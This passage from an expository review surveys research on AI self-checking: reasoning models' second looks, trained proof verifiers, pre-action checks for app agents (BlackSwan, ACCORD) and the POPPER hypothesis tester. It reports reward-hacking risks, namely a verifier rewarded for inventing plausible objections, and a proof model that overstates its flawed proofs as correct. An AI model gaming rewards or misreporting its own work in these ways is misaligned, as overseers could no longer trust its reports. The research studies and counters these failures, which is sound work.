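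Kang and colleagues also tried to teach better second looks by example. They fine-tuned two small models on solutions to the same problems, varying from none to all the share of solutions in which the writer makes a mistake and then corrects it. Whatever the share, the models followed a wrong answer with a right one only about 4% to 6% of the time. Training on solutions with more second looks of any kind did raise scores. Models trained on solutions that stated six answers scored about 4 points higher than models trained on solutions that stated one, but nearly all of the improvement was in their first answers.

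If second looks do so little, cutting them off could save tokens. One test used a small model to detect Qwen3-8B's first answer and another to predict from the question whether more reflection might help. Qwen3-8B then used 24.5% fewer tokens and lost 2.9 points of accuracy. That trade is reasonable for homework help but poor wherever a wrong answer has serious consequences.

### Repeating the same mistake

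Each of these problems has one right answer, but *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) used a task with many acceptable answers and a few strict rules. It asked eight models to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting answer is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy a known question. Three models judged each attempt, and it failed if any of them objected.

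The models then had to explain what was wrong with their failed questions, write themselves advice and try again. On average, the share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But the models retried only the questions that had failed, so their score could not fall, just as in the studies that Huang and colleagues criticized. A plain retry with no advice did about as well as two of the three kinds of advice. The third kind, a written explanation of the fault, did better by roughly one question. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from having a second try.

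When a retry failed, it failed in the same way as before 85% of the time. That is only ten points above the 75% expected by chance, since a few kinds of fault, such as reusing a known question, accounted for most failures. The judges also agreed only moderately with people who graded a sample of the questions. Still, these models had information about which of their answers were wrong, which a model lacks in an unaided second look, and they often could not use it. In one case, o4-mini picked a well-known riddle about lily pads, stated the rule against using questions from the test, and wrongly classified the riddle as not from the test. It picked the same riddle on the retry.

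### Finding the first wrong step

The alternative to a second look is starting over. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) worked out mathematically when a second look can work better. They treat a solution as a chain of n steps, each right with probability p. A fresh attempt then succeeds with probability pⁿ, which shrinks quickly as solutions get longer. For 20 steps that are each right 80% of the time, the probability is about 1.2%, so a model would need about 87 fresh attempts on average to succeed.

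Now suppose that after each failure a check identifies the first wrong step, and the model restarts from just before it. Each step goes wrong 0.25 times on average before it goes right, so the model fails an average of five times over the 20 steps and needs six attempts. Wolf and colleagues prove a theorem with weaker assumptions than this example. The number of attempts still grows only polynomially with the length of the solution if the check has just a reasonable chance of finding the first wrong step, perhaps after seeing the same failure several times.

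A check that detects only late errors is nearly useless by comparison. If the model must fix every error in the second half of a solution before the check detects earlier ones, its chance of getting the opening step right does not improve for at least 2^(n/2) attempts, or 1,024 in the example, because it keeps revising later steps while the early error remains.

The same analysis gives a reason to prefer refuting steps to endorsing them. Ruling out a wrong step also rules out everything that could follow from it. A single endorsement of a wrong step, however, lowers the chance of reaching a correct solution.

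### Training a model to judge answers

If finding the mistake is the hard part, researchers can train a model specifically to do that. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), the model first writes several solutions to each training problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong by its final answer. The researchers throw out malformed solutions and any problem the model never solved. Then they show the model a problem with one of its own solutions and ask whether the solution is correct. The model earns a reward if its verdict matches the program's. It gets no reward for solving problems and does not have to say where a mistake is.

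Each batch contains as many right solutions as wrong ones. Otherwise, a model that was usually right could earn most of the reward by approving everything. In a balanced batch, the average reward is (1 + c − f)/2, where c is the catch rate and f the false rejection rate. Approving everything and rejecting everything both earn one half. To earn more, the model must reject wrong answers more often than right ones, which also makes surviving a check evidence that an answer is right.

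The table compares this with ordinary training, which rewards the model for solving problems. The solving columns give average accuracy on six sets of competition and other hard problems. For the judging columns, the models assessed solutions written by a different model.

| Size of Qwen2.5 model | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
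|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Surprisingly, a model trained only to judge answers solves problems about as well as one trained to solve them. Its solutions are also shorter, with the largest model using about a quarter as many tokens. In another test, GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into half-finished solutions, and the model trained to judge recovered more often than the one trained to solve.

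Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to judge solutions, but the table supports this only for the two smaller models. The 7-billion-parameter model became almost as good a judge by learning to solve. It also did worse on the 2025 AIME after training to judge, with 11.7% against 18.1%. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave it the best average, 40.3%. Even the best judge in the table was wrong about three solutions in ten. Nobody knows whether the pattern holds for much larger models.

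### Checking the checker

Marking the final answer right or wrong doesn't help with proofs, where the question often gives the answer and the argument is what counts. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check proofs written in ordinary language. Mathematicians scored machine-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The model describes the faults it finds in a proof and gives its own score. Its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the mathematician's.

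This reward has a loophole. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0 because a key lemma is false. A verifier that misses the false lemma, objects to a correct calculation and also gives 0 earns the full reward. Inventing a plausible objection is easier than finding the actual error in a long proof, so training can push the verifier towards inventing objections. Rewarding each reported fault would be worse, because it would also reward invented faults in sound proofs. The reward that Shao and colleagues used is at least lower when the verifier rejects a sound proof. But an invented fault in a bad proof also does harm, since whoever revises the proof will rework a correct step and leave the false lemma in place.

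To fix this, the researchers added a second check, which they call meta-verification. Mathematicians graded the verifier's critiques by whether the alleged faults existed and justified the score. The researchers trained another model on these grades and multiplied the verifier's reward by the grade this model gave its critique. A correct score supported by imaginary faults now receives little or no reward. The average grade of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The verifier was trained to get high grades from the same model that measured this improvement, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

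The second check is useful partly because deciding whether one particular step fails takes less skill than searching a whole proof for a step that might. Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs without people. They ran the verifier many times on each proof and applied the second check to every alleged fault. If enough critiques with the lowest score held up, the proof got that score, and if no alleged fault held up, it got a 1. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely.

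When the researchers asked the proof-writing model to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made honest assessment part of its reward. The verifier's score for the proof counts for 76% of the reward, and the quality of the model's self-assessment counts for the other 24%. The self-assessment earns more the closer its score is to the verifier's, and it must also pass the second check. If it passes that check with full marks, the rewards are as follows.

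| Verifier's score for the proof | Score the model gives itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting that a proof has failed always earns the model a higher reward than claiming the proof is correct, but a lower reward than a correct proof. The model can therefore do best by finding and fixing errors in its proof before submitting it.

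For the hardest problems, the system wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best of them using the criticism. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

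### Requiring a unanimous panel

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, built a successor from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. It officially entered the 2026 IMO and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold, without tools or a formal proof checker. They trained one version on written proofs and critiques, and another by reinforcement learning to write proofs. For the second, they copied most of DeepSeek's reward but left out the 24% of it that was for honest self-assessment. Evidently, a model can reach this level without that part if separate verifiers check the proofs.

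During the search, each of the two versions judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 judgments. To test this rule, the researchers had a jury of three other companies' models decide which of 300 proofs of practice problems were correct. The last column shows how much acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct.

| Who judged | Full marks needed | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Factor |
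|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 of 8 | 68.4% | 22.8% | 2.4 |
| Version trained to write proofs | 8 of 8 | 87.6% | 64.2% | 2.9 |
| Version trained on proofs and critiques | 8 of 8 | 95.5% | 69.1% | 6.9 |
| Both trained versions | 12 of 16 | 74.6% | 30.9% | 2.7 |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 83.0% | 59.4% | 2.4 |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 98.9% | 81.3% | 17 |

The version trained to write proofs was much stricter than the original model but hardly better at telling correct proofs from wrong ones. Combining the two trained versions helped because they made different mistakes. The version trained on critiques accepted eight wrong proofs, and the other rejected six of them. The factor of 17 is rough because it is based on the two wrong proofs that both versions accepted.

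Rejecting four out of five correct proofs is tolerable here because a rejected proof stays in the pool, usually ranks high enough for the system to revise it, and can still be submitted if the system finds nothing better. Accepting a wrong proof does more damage, because the model that wrote it then stops looking for another.

The criticism also seems to help more than extra attempts. Working alone, the version trained to write proofs made 128 attempts at each of 30 practice problems and produced accepted proofs for 7 of them. Then 128 revisions based on criticism raised the number to 12. In a separate comparison with a looser standard of acceptance, another 128 fresh attempts raised the number only from 13 to 14.

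Some errors got past all the graders. At the IMO, the system's verifiers and the outside jury both put its total at about 32 points because they gave too much credit to its attempts at the two problems it failed to solve. On the practice problems, one of the two wrong proofs that the panel accepted had only a small formal slip. The other claimed to find the best possible value for a quantity, but an explicit counterexample refutes it. Both trained versions and the original model had judged this proof eight times each, and they gave it full marks all 24 times.

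## Looking for evidence against an action before taking it

An agent that is about to send a payment or delete an email can often look up facts that would show the action to be a mistake, whereas a model judging a written proof has little to go on but its own reasoning. The agent needs to check in advance because many actions are hard to undo. Oh and colleagues built BlackSwan, a procedure that makes an agent search for such facts before every action that changes something. They compared it with ACCORD, a confirmation-oriented check that Jiang and colleagues had published five months earlier, and ran an experiment that separates the effect of looking for errors from the other differences between the two systems.

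Both teams used AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps filled with the emails, payments, notes and orders of fictitious users. The agent writes short pieces of code that call the apps' functions. When it declares a task finished, a program runs an average of eight checks on the result, and the task counts as completed only if all of them pass. The 417 challenge tasks take more steps and involve more apps than the 168 normal tasks.

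### The third cancellation

In one task, the user has a phone alarm for every work meeting and asks the agent to disable the alarms for meetings that coworkers have cancelled by email. Three coworkers have cancelled, two in emails titled "Cancel Meeting?" and one in an email titled "Skip this time?" that reads "Cannot make it." The agent searches for "cancel meeting", finds two emails and writes code to delete the first alarm. Before the code runs, BlackSwan takes the agent through four steps.

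1. **Prediction.** The agent states what should be true once the code has run. It may not claim to have dealt with "all" of something unless this one piece of code does so.
2. **Suspicions.** A program lists every variable and function call in the code, including optional settings that the agent left alone. The agent writes down up to five ways in which its prediction could turn out false and ties each one to an item on that list. The instructions suggest five kinds: the code may act on the wrong thing, miss some things, use a wrong value or function, run into something already in the app (such as old items in a shopping cart), or overlook part of the request.
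3. **Tests.** The agent can no longer change its suspicions. It writes code that reads from the apps without altering them, then marks each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or deferred, and gives its evidence.
4. **Decision.** A single confirmed suspicion blocks the code, and the agent writes a replacement with the verdicts in front of it. Otherwise the code runs.

In the first round, the agent raised the possibility that deleting an alarm was not the same as disabling it. The documentation confirmed this, so the agent rewrote the code to disable the two alarms it had identified so far. In the second, it raised the possibility that other coworkers had cancelled in different words. It searched for phrases such as "postpone" and "cannot make", found the third email and disabled all three alarms.

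ACCORD's verifier also caught the difference between deleting and disabling. When the agent proposed to finish, the verifier checked for missed cancellations by searching for "cancel". It found the two emails it already knew about and one about a cancelled reunion, and approved. Like the student in Wason's game who kept trying numbers that went up by two, the verifier used a test that could not disprove its assumption, in this case that every cancellation contains the word "cancel".

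In a second example, the user asks whether they recently returned a crescent wrench. The agent searches for that phrase in the names of the returned products, doesn't find it and proposes to answer "no". ACCORD's verifier sees that the user returned a "Craftsman 8-Inch Adjustable Wrench" but still approves the answer. BlackSwan's agent suspects that this is a crescent wrench under another name, looks it up and finds that the shop classes it as a crescent wrench.

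### Results on AppWorld

Oh and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the difference, so the overall scores matter more. The table shows the share of tasks completed with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B as the underlying model. ReAct, the usual way to run an agent, alternates between reasoning and acting and executes every action immediately. ACE adds a "playbook" of strategies and pitfalls collected from earlier training tasks.

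| | Normal, thinking | Challenge, thinking | Normal, no thinking | Challenge, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 72.4% | 58.4% | 70.0% | 48.0% |
| ACE | 80.2% | 65.5% | 74.2% | 56.3% |
| ACCORD, published score | 81.5% | 69.8% | – | – |
| ACCORD, rebuilt | 79.4% | 63.5% | 76.2% | 55.0% |
| BlackSwan | 88.3% | 84.7% | 84.1% | 81.5% |

On the challenge tasks, BlackSwan leads the best competing score by 14.9 points with thinking and 25.2 points without it. The 25.2-point lead overstates BlackSwan's advantage. No code for ACCORD was available, so Oh and colleagues rebuilt it from its description and had to settle many details themselves. To treat all methods alike, they gave each one a single worked example in its prompt. The rebuilt ACCORD does much better on the challenge tasks with three examples, reaching 71.9% with thinking and 69.3% without. BlackSwan's scores without thinking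 stay within about three points whether it gets no examples or three. BlackSwan still has a large lead over ACCORD's best scores, at 12 or 13 points in both modes.

ACCORD may also be a weak example of confirmation. In Jiang and colleagues' own tests on the challenge tasks, it raised GPT-5-mini's score from 42.0% to 62.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 73.4% to 84.2%. But ACCORD also gives the acting agent advice, such as to survey the apps before starting and to read a note before assuming what it contains. This advice alone raised GPT-5-mini's score to 60.4%, so the verifier added only 2.2 points, compared with 6 on the normal tasks. Asking the model to refine each action without consulting the apps lowered its score slightly, from 42.0% to 40.1%.

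BlackSwan also helped on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. It raised the success rate from 38.1% with ReAct to 50.8%. Part of this gain may come from extra information, because the instructions for raising and testing suspicions also explained how the shop works, including that every request had been written for a product in the catalogue. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, ReAct already succeeded 98.8% of the time, so BlackSwan could add almost nothing.

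### Writing the suspicions down first

BlackSwan and ACCORD differ in too many ways for their scores to show that refutation works better than confirmation. Oh and colleagues therefore varied two features of BlackSwan separately, using the challenge tasks with thinking turned off. The verifier looked either for ways the action could be wrong or for what had to be true for it to be right. It also either wrote these points down before testing them or formed them during testing without writing them down first.

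| | Written down and fixed before testing | Formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could the action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for it to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking for refutation instead of confirmation adds 5.6 points with a written list, but only 0.1 without one. The list also improves confirmation by 3.4 points, though this is not much larger than the ordinary variation between runs (BlackSwan's standard deviation over three runs was 2.9 points in this mode).

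For comparison, the paper gives ACCORD's score with three worked examples, 69.3%, so the ablation probably used three examples too. ACCORD's score with one example, 55.0%, would then be the wrong comparison. Measured against 69.3%, BlackSwan leads by 12.3 points. Of these, 3.3 come from differences unrelated to the direction of the question or to the list, and 3.4 come from writing down the conditions to confirm. The refutation itself, turning those conditions into suspicions, adds the other 5.6 points, less than half of the lead.

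One possible reason the instruction to refute does nothing without a list is that a model that comes up with objections while it reads can easily settle for ones it has already answered. After finding two emails titled "Cancel Meeting?", it may search again for others with that title and treat the result as confirmation. It has then followed the instruction to look for errors but has read the same emails as a model looking for confirmation. If the list includes the possibility that somebody cancelled in other words, the model has to return a verdict on that possibility, which it can't reach by searching for "cancel" again. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, take a similar precaution with scientific hypotheses by having a model design each test without seeing the data.

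The experiment doesn't show whether it matters that the model lists its suspicions before it sees the evidence, or only that it writes them down and has to answer each one. Having the model read the evidence first and then write its list would distinguish the two.

Some evidence suggests that giving models a place to write an objection is enough to make them reject more flawed problems. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) gave models pairs of problems, one sound and the other impossible to solve because of a flaw. One version of the prompt didn't tell the models to check anything, but its answer form had a field for the type of defect and the reason. Claude Opus 5 rejected 12 of 30 flawed problems without this field and all 30 with it. Opus 4.8 went from 9 to 30, but it also solved fewer of the sound problems (19 instead of 24) and wrongly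 called two of them flawed.

A bare instruction to look for opposing evidence can help. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had agents answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents after the user had suggested a wrong answer. Telling the agents to seek evidence against the suggestion raised accuracy by 23.0 points for one Qwen model and 30.1 for GLM-5, but lowered it by 10.5 for MiniMax M2.5. These agents had no other check, whereas both of the verifiers without a list in Oh and colleagues' experiment were already reading the apps to test each action. An instruction can make an agent check when it otherwise wouldn't, but it seems to do less for an agent that is already checking.

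A check that looks for confirmation can also be written down. *StateMirror* (2026) does this for coding agents by listing what an action assumes, such as that a file exists, and testing each assumption without changing anything. This corresponds to the 76.0% cell of the table. It is better suited to catching mistakes about the state of a computer, where the assumptions are easy to list, than mistakes about what the user wanted.

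### What a rejection is worth

BlackSwan checks the action that ends a task differently, by looking for any part of the request that is not done yet. At the rates given earlier, it rejects this action about seven times as often in failed tasks as in successful ones (20.7% versus 2.9%). It raises no rejection in 97.1% of successful tasks and 79.3% of failed ones, a ratio of only 1.2.

Suppose the agent attempts 1,000 tasks and completes 847, as in the challenge results with thinking. About 32 of the 153 failures and 25 of the 847 successes would end with a rejection. A task that ends with a rejection has a 56% chance of being a failure, compared with 15% for all tasks. A task that ends without one has an 87% chance of being a success, barely more than the 85% for all tasks.

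These percentages group tasks by how they ended after any revision, so they are not a catch rate and a false rejection rate. For example, if the agent tries to finish with one alarm still on, the check rejects the attempt and the agent then disables the alarm, the task ends in success and this correct rejection counts towards the 2.9%. Assuming that every failed task was already wrong when the agent first tried to finish, the check caught 57 of 178 wrong attempts to finish (32%) if all 25 rejections in successful tasks were correct, and 32 of 153 (21%) if none were, so it missed most of them either way.

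Earlier checks reject far more actions. BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of all the actions it examined, and ACCORD rejected 8.4%. Many of BlackSwan's rejections may have been unnecessary, but an unnecessary rejection does little harm if the agent's next draft is just as good.

Oh and colleagues attribute the difference to the burden of proof. ACCORD's instructions tell the verifier to approve an action if it can't decide, while BlackSwan requires the action to survive an attempt at refutation. But BlackSwan also runs the code when a suspicion remains unresolved, so the two treat doubtful cases in much the same way. They differ more clearly in how much they read. On tasks that ended in failure, BlackSwan looked up 0.91 new pieces of information per check and ACCORD 0.26. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures, none of its checks had read anything from the app where the mistake occurred, compared with 11.3%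 for BlackSwan.

### What it costs

All this reading is expensive. The next table compares five models on the challenge tasks with thinking. Oh and colleagues priced every model's tokens at the same rate to measure how much text each method uses. The last column divides BlackSwan's extra cost per task by the extra share of tasks it completes.

| Model | ReAct | ACCORD | BlackSwan | BlackSwan's cost relative to ReAct | Cost of each extra completed task |
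|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2% | 8.6% | 27.6% | 2.3 times | $1.33 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.8% | 13.7% | 34.8% | 3.2 times | $1.05 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.0% | 63.1% | 73.9% | 5.8 times | $1.19 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.4% | 63.5% | 84.7% | 9.4 times | $1.52 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77.5% | 76.7% | 83.5% | 8.9 times | $5.37 |

BlackSwan improved every model's score, while ACCORD slightly lowered the scores of three of the five. Each score comes from a single run, except for Qwen3.5-27B's, so small differences mean little. The paper reports that Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3-4B and MiniMax M2.7 handled between 1.5 and 9.4 times as much text with BlackSwan as with ReAct. The low figure counts only the text that Qwen3-4B writes, and the high one includes the text that Qwen3.5-27B reads.

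With Qwen3.5-27B, reading accounts for more than 90% of BlackSwan's cost because every question sends the model its whole history again. A provider that stores the repeated part could charge much less. Letting the model write more doesn't alone explain the gains. ACCORD with thinking wrote about 10,500 tokens per challenge task and completed 63.5% of the tasks, while BlackSwan without thinking wrote 7,300 and completed 81.5%.

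The check is worse value for a model that seldom fails, as the last row shows. Switching to a better model, where one is available, may cost less than adding the check. GLM-5.3-Flash with no check completed more tasks than MiniMax M2.7 did with BlackSwan, at about a seventh of the cost when both are priced alike, although the two set-ups used different worked examples. Spending five dollars to prevent one failure would be reasonable for a bank transfer but not for a playlist.

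### Mistakes that remain

Every agent's most common error was failing to make a required change. Checks on proposed actions can't easily catch these omissions, because the agent never proposes the missing action. With Qwen3.5-27B, BlackSwan missed 16.1 required changes per 100 challenge tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. It also made 39% fewer changes with wrong values and 26% fewer unwanted changes. Suspicions such as "there may be other cancellations" help with omissions, as does the end-of-task question about unfinished work, but neither works if the agent doesn't think of the missing item.

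Omissions are hard to notice in other kinds of text as well. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in AI-written explanations of moral judgements. Readers noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions. Models also had trouble with omissions. Their detection rate rose from 31% to 79% when the prompt named the types of error to look for. It reached 90% when the prompt asked specifically about omissions, but the models then raised false alarms half the time. An agent, however, can check a suspected omission against the apps before acting on it.

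The agent can still act after a check finds a problem. It gets three attempts to rewrite its code, and the third rewrite runs even if the check has found something wrong with it. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, which is sensible in a simulation, but with real money it would be safer to stop and ask the user.

Asking the user is also the only way to resolve an ambiguous instruction. If somebody wants to split a bill with "the team", there may be no message in the inbox that shows whether this includes a contractor who was at the dinner. BlackSwan defers a suspicion based only on a different reading of the request, so it doesn't block the payment. But the same suspicion can return with each new proposal, and the agent then investigates it again without getting closer to an answer. Oh and colleagues suggest treating a recurring suspicion as a sign that the agent should ask the user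 what they meant.

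## Statistical falsification tests for scientific hypotheses

A scientific hypothesis such as "this gene regulates that protein" is hard to refute with a single result, because measurements vary by chance. In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025), Huang and colleagues combined language-model agents with statistical tests to deal with this. They named their system POPPER after the philosopher Karl Popper, although it tries to refute the opposite of the hypothesis under study.

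### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

Suppose a biologist suspects that a gene called ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. A statistician would start from the opposite claim, called the null hypothesis, that ZAP70 has no effect on interleukin-2. The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. With a p-value of 0.01, luck alone would produce such a result about once in a hundred studies.

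A test that rejects the null hypothesis whenever p is below 0.1 will wrongly reject a true null hypothesis about 10% of the time. This is the false positive rate, also called the type I error rate or α. Power is the share of real effects that the test detects. POPPER is designed to keep α at 10% while running several tests of the same hypothesis.

1. A design agent derives a measurable implication of the hypothesis and plans a test of it. The agent sees the column names and an example row of each data table, but not the rest of the data. It criticizes its own plan and may revise it.
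2. A relevance checker, which is also a language model, scores the plan from 0.1 to 1. In the published logs, plans with a score of 0.8 went ahead and plans with 0.6 went back to the design agent.
3. An execution agent writes and runs code that analyses the data and returns a p-value.
4. A program converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies a running total by it. If the total reaches a threshold, POPPER rejects the null hypothesis and declares the biologist's hypothesis validated. Otherwise it plans another test, up to a maximum of three or five.

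### Adding up the evidence

If a null hypothesis is true, five independent tests have a 41% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.1 by luck, so POPPER can't simply stop at the first one. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains that combining p-values from a sequence of tests usually requires special corrections, and that e-values are better suited to this.

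An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes e-values in terms of betting. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis, and each test multiplies the gambler's money by its e-value. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is at best fair, so the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten dollars, no matter when they stop. This is why POPPER's threshold is 1/α, which is 10 for α = 0.1.

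The conversion from p-values is

e = k p^(k − 1)

where k is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The published results match k = 0.5, which gives e = 0.5/√p. If the null hypothesis is true and p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this averages exactly 1. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the total unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. A single test reaches 10 only if p is 0.0025 or lower, which is the price of being allowed to keep testing.

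POPPER's tests of ZAP70 went like this.

| Test | p-value | Factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does its protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does its activity vary with that of the pathway's genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that change its activity also change the pathway's activity? | no result | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Do people with rare variants of the gene have different immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.7 |

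The paper gives the final total as 30.78, and the small difference comes from rounding. It lists no p-value for the third test, but the total makes sense only if the failed test counted as p = 1, which contributes a factor of 0.5. Without that factor, the total would be about 61.5. The paper's written algorithm skips failed tests, so it doesn't match what the program did here. In the log for another gene, LCP2, the execution agent also reported a p-value of 1 for a test it couldn't run. Counting failed tests this way only makes validation harder, and ZAP70 passes either way.

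### Error rates, power and human experts

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 published findings from sociology, biology, the humanities, economics, engineering and the study of science itself. They report one pooled result for these six fields, so readers can't compare POPPER's performance between fields. They also used two sets of hypotheses about genes that regulate the immune signals interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma. To make false hypotheses, they shuffled the columns of the data to remove any relationship between them.

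The table gives the false positive rate, then the power.

| | Six fields | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3%, 63.8% | 8.2%, 58.0% | 8.5%, 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13.4%, 61.0% | 34.0%, 89.7% | 30.0%, 71.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1%, 74.1% | 26.4%, 80.0% | 17.3%, 65.0% |
| Coding model that criticizes and revises its own work | 11.7%, 47.6% | 10.0%, 18.3% | 6.7%, 6.7% |

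Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, assumes that the tests are independent and that the decision to stop testing doesn't depend on the results. POPPER validates far more false hypotheses when either the e-values or the relevance checker is removed.

When the candidate answer is a hypothesis, the test's false positive rate is 1 − c and its power is 1 − f, where c is the catch rate and f is the false rejection rate. Validation by POPPER multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by the power divided by the false positive rate, which is about 6 or 7. By contrast, the self-revising model's approval of an interferon-gamma hypothesis doesn't change the odds, because the model approved true and false ones equally often.

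These results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER validated 84% of the true interleukin-2 hypotheses but also 78% of the false ones. The formulas were the same, but they can't correct for badly chosen or badly executed tests.

Most hypotheses that pass a test can still be false if few of the candidates were true. If 100 of 1,000 genes regulate interleukin-2, POPPER would validate 58 true hypotheses and 74 false ones at the rates in the table, for a false discovery rate of 56%. Huang and colleagues warn against treating validated hypotheses as true discoveries for this reason, and point to a correction for e-values that limits the false discovery rate across many hypotheses. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) builds on research into that correction and contrasts its aim with POPPER's aim of limiting errors for one hypothesis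 at a time.

Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians tested 18 of the interleukin-2 hypotheses, half of them true, using the same data as POPPER. Their error rate and power did not differ significantly from POPPER's. POPPER finished 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. The sample is too small to establish that POPPER is as accurate as the experts. Even if one had validated eight of the nine true hypotheses and the other five, the difference would not have been significant.

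### What POPPER tries to refute

The design agent's instructions call each test a "falsification test" of the main hypothesis. But a successful test refutes the null hypothesis and so supports the main one. In BlackSwan, the check on agents' actions, a confirmed suspicion by contrast counts against the action the agent wants to take.

POPPER can still be a demanding test. A false hypothesis survives only about one time in ten in these experiments, so it risks failing, as Mayo's idea of a severe test requires. The name is misleading mainly when POPPER finds nothing, because failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't refute the hypothesis under study. The effect may be too small for the data, or the agent may have chosen weak tests. At the interleukin-2 rates, 42% of true hypotheses fail, and a hypothesis that starts with a 50% chance of being true still has a 31% chance after failing.

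The POPPER paper formally defines a hypothesis as "unvalidated" when the tests fail to reject the null hypothesis. However, the instructions for the model that writes POPPER's final report require it to conclude "False" in that case. A user would therefore see 42% of the true hypotheses reported as false.

Each test also reverses Popper's logic. Refuting a hypothesis requires a prediction that must hold if the hypothesis is true, whereas POPPER's guarantee requires that the test find no effect beyond chance if the gene does *not* regulate interleukin-2. One test found no sign that ZAP70's protein binds to the pathway's proteins, but this didn't refute the hypothesis, since a gene can regulate a protein indirectly. POPPER halved the total and continued testing.

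### A correlation with another cause

A gene that helps white blood cells change shape, but has nothing to do with interleukin-2, will be most active in tissues full of white blood cells, such as blood and the spleen. Immune cells also make interleukin-2, so the gene's activity and interleukin-2 levels will be correlated across tissues. If POPPER measures this correlation and gets a p-value of 0.001, the e-value is 15.8, which is enough to validate a hypothesis linking the gene to interleukin-2 in one test.

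The arithmetic is correct and the correlation is real, but the null hypothesis that the gene doesn't regulate interleukin-2 is also true. The test assumes that there would then be no correlation, and that assumption fails here because the presence of immune cells is a confounder that influences both measurements. Collecting data from more tissues would make matters worse by making the p-value even smaller. The 10% limit doesn't prevent this error because it only protects against correlations that arise by chance.

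After three tests of whether LCP2 regulates interleukin-2, the combined evidence score was only 0.41. The fourth test found that the gene was much more active in three immune tissues than in 51 other tissues. The p-value of 0.00008 multiplied the score by 56, raising it to 22.7. This counts as a success because the benchmark lists LCP2 as a regulator of interleukin-2, but any gene with some other role in immune cells could pass the same test.

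In a run on another gene, RAB39A, the design agent rejected this same test for that reason. For LCP2, it argued that a gene that doesn't regulate interleukin-2 has no need to be more active in immune tissue, but such a gene could still be more active there. The relevance checker then gave the test 0.8. Its scoring guide covers how strong the evidence would be and how closely the test relates to the biology, but doesn't directly cover whether the same result could appear if the hypothesis were false.

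The false positive rates in the table don't measure how common this problem is, because shuffling the columns removes all correlations, including confounded ones. Real data about a false hypothesis would still contain the confounded correlations.

### Safeguards and how they failed

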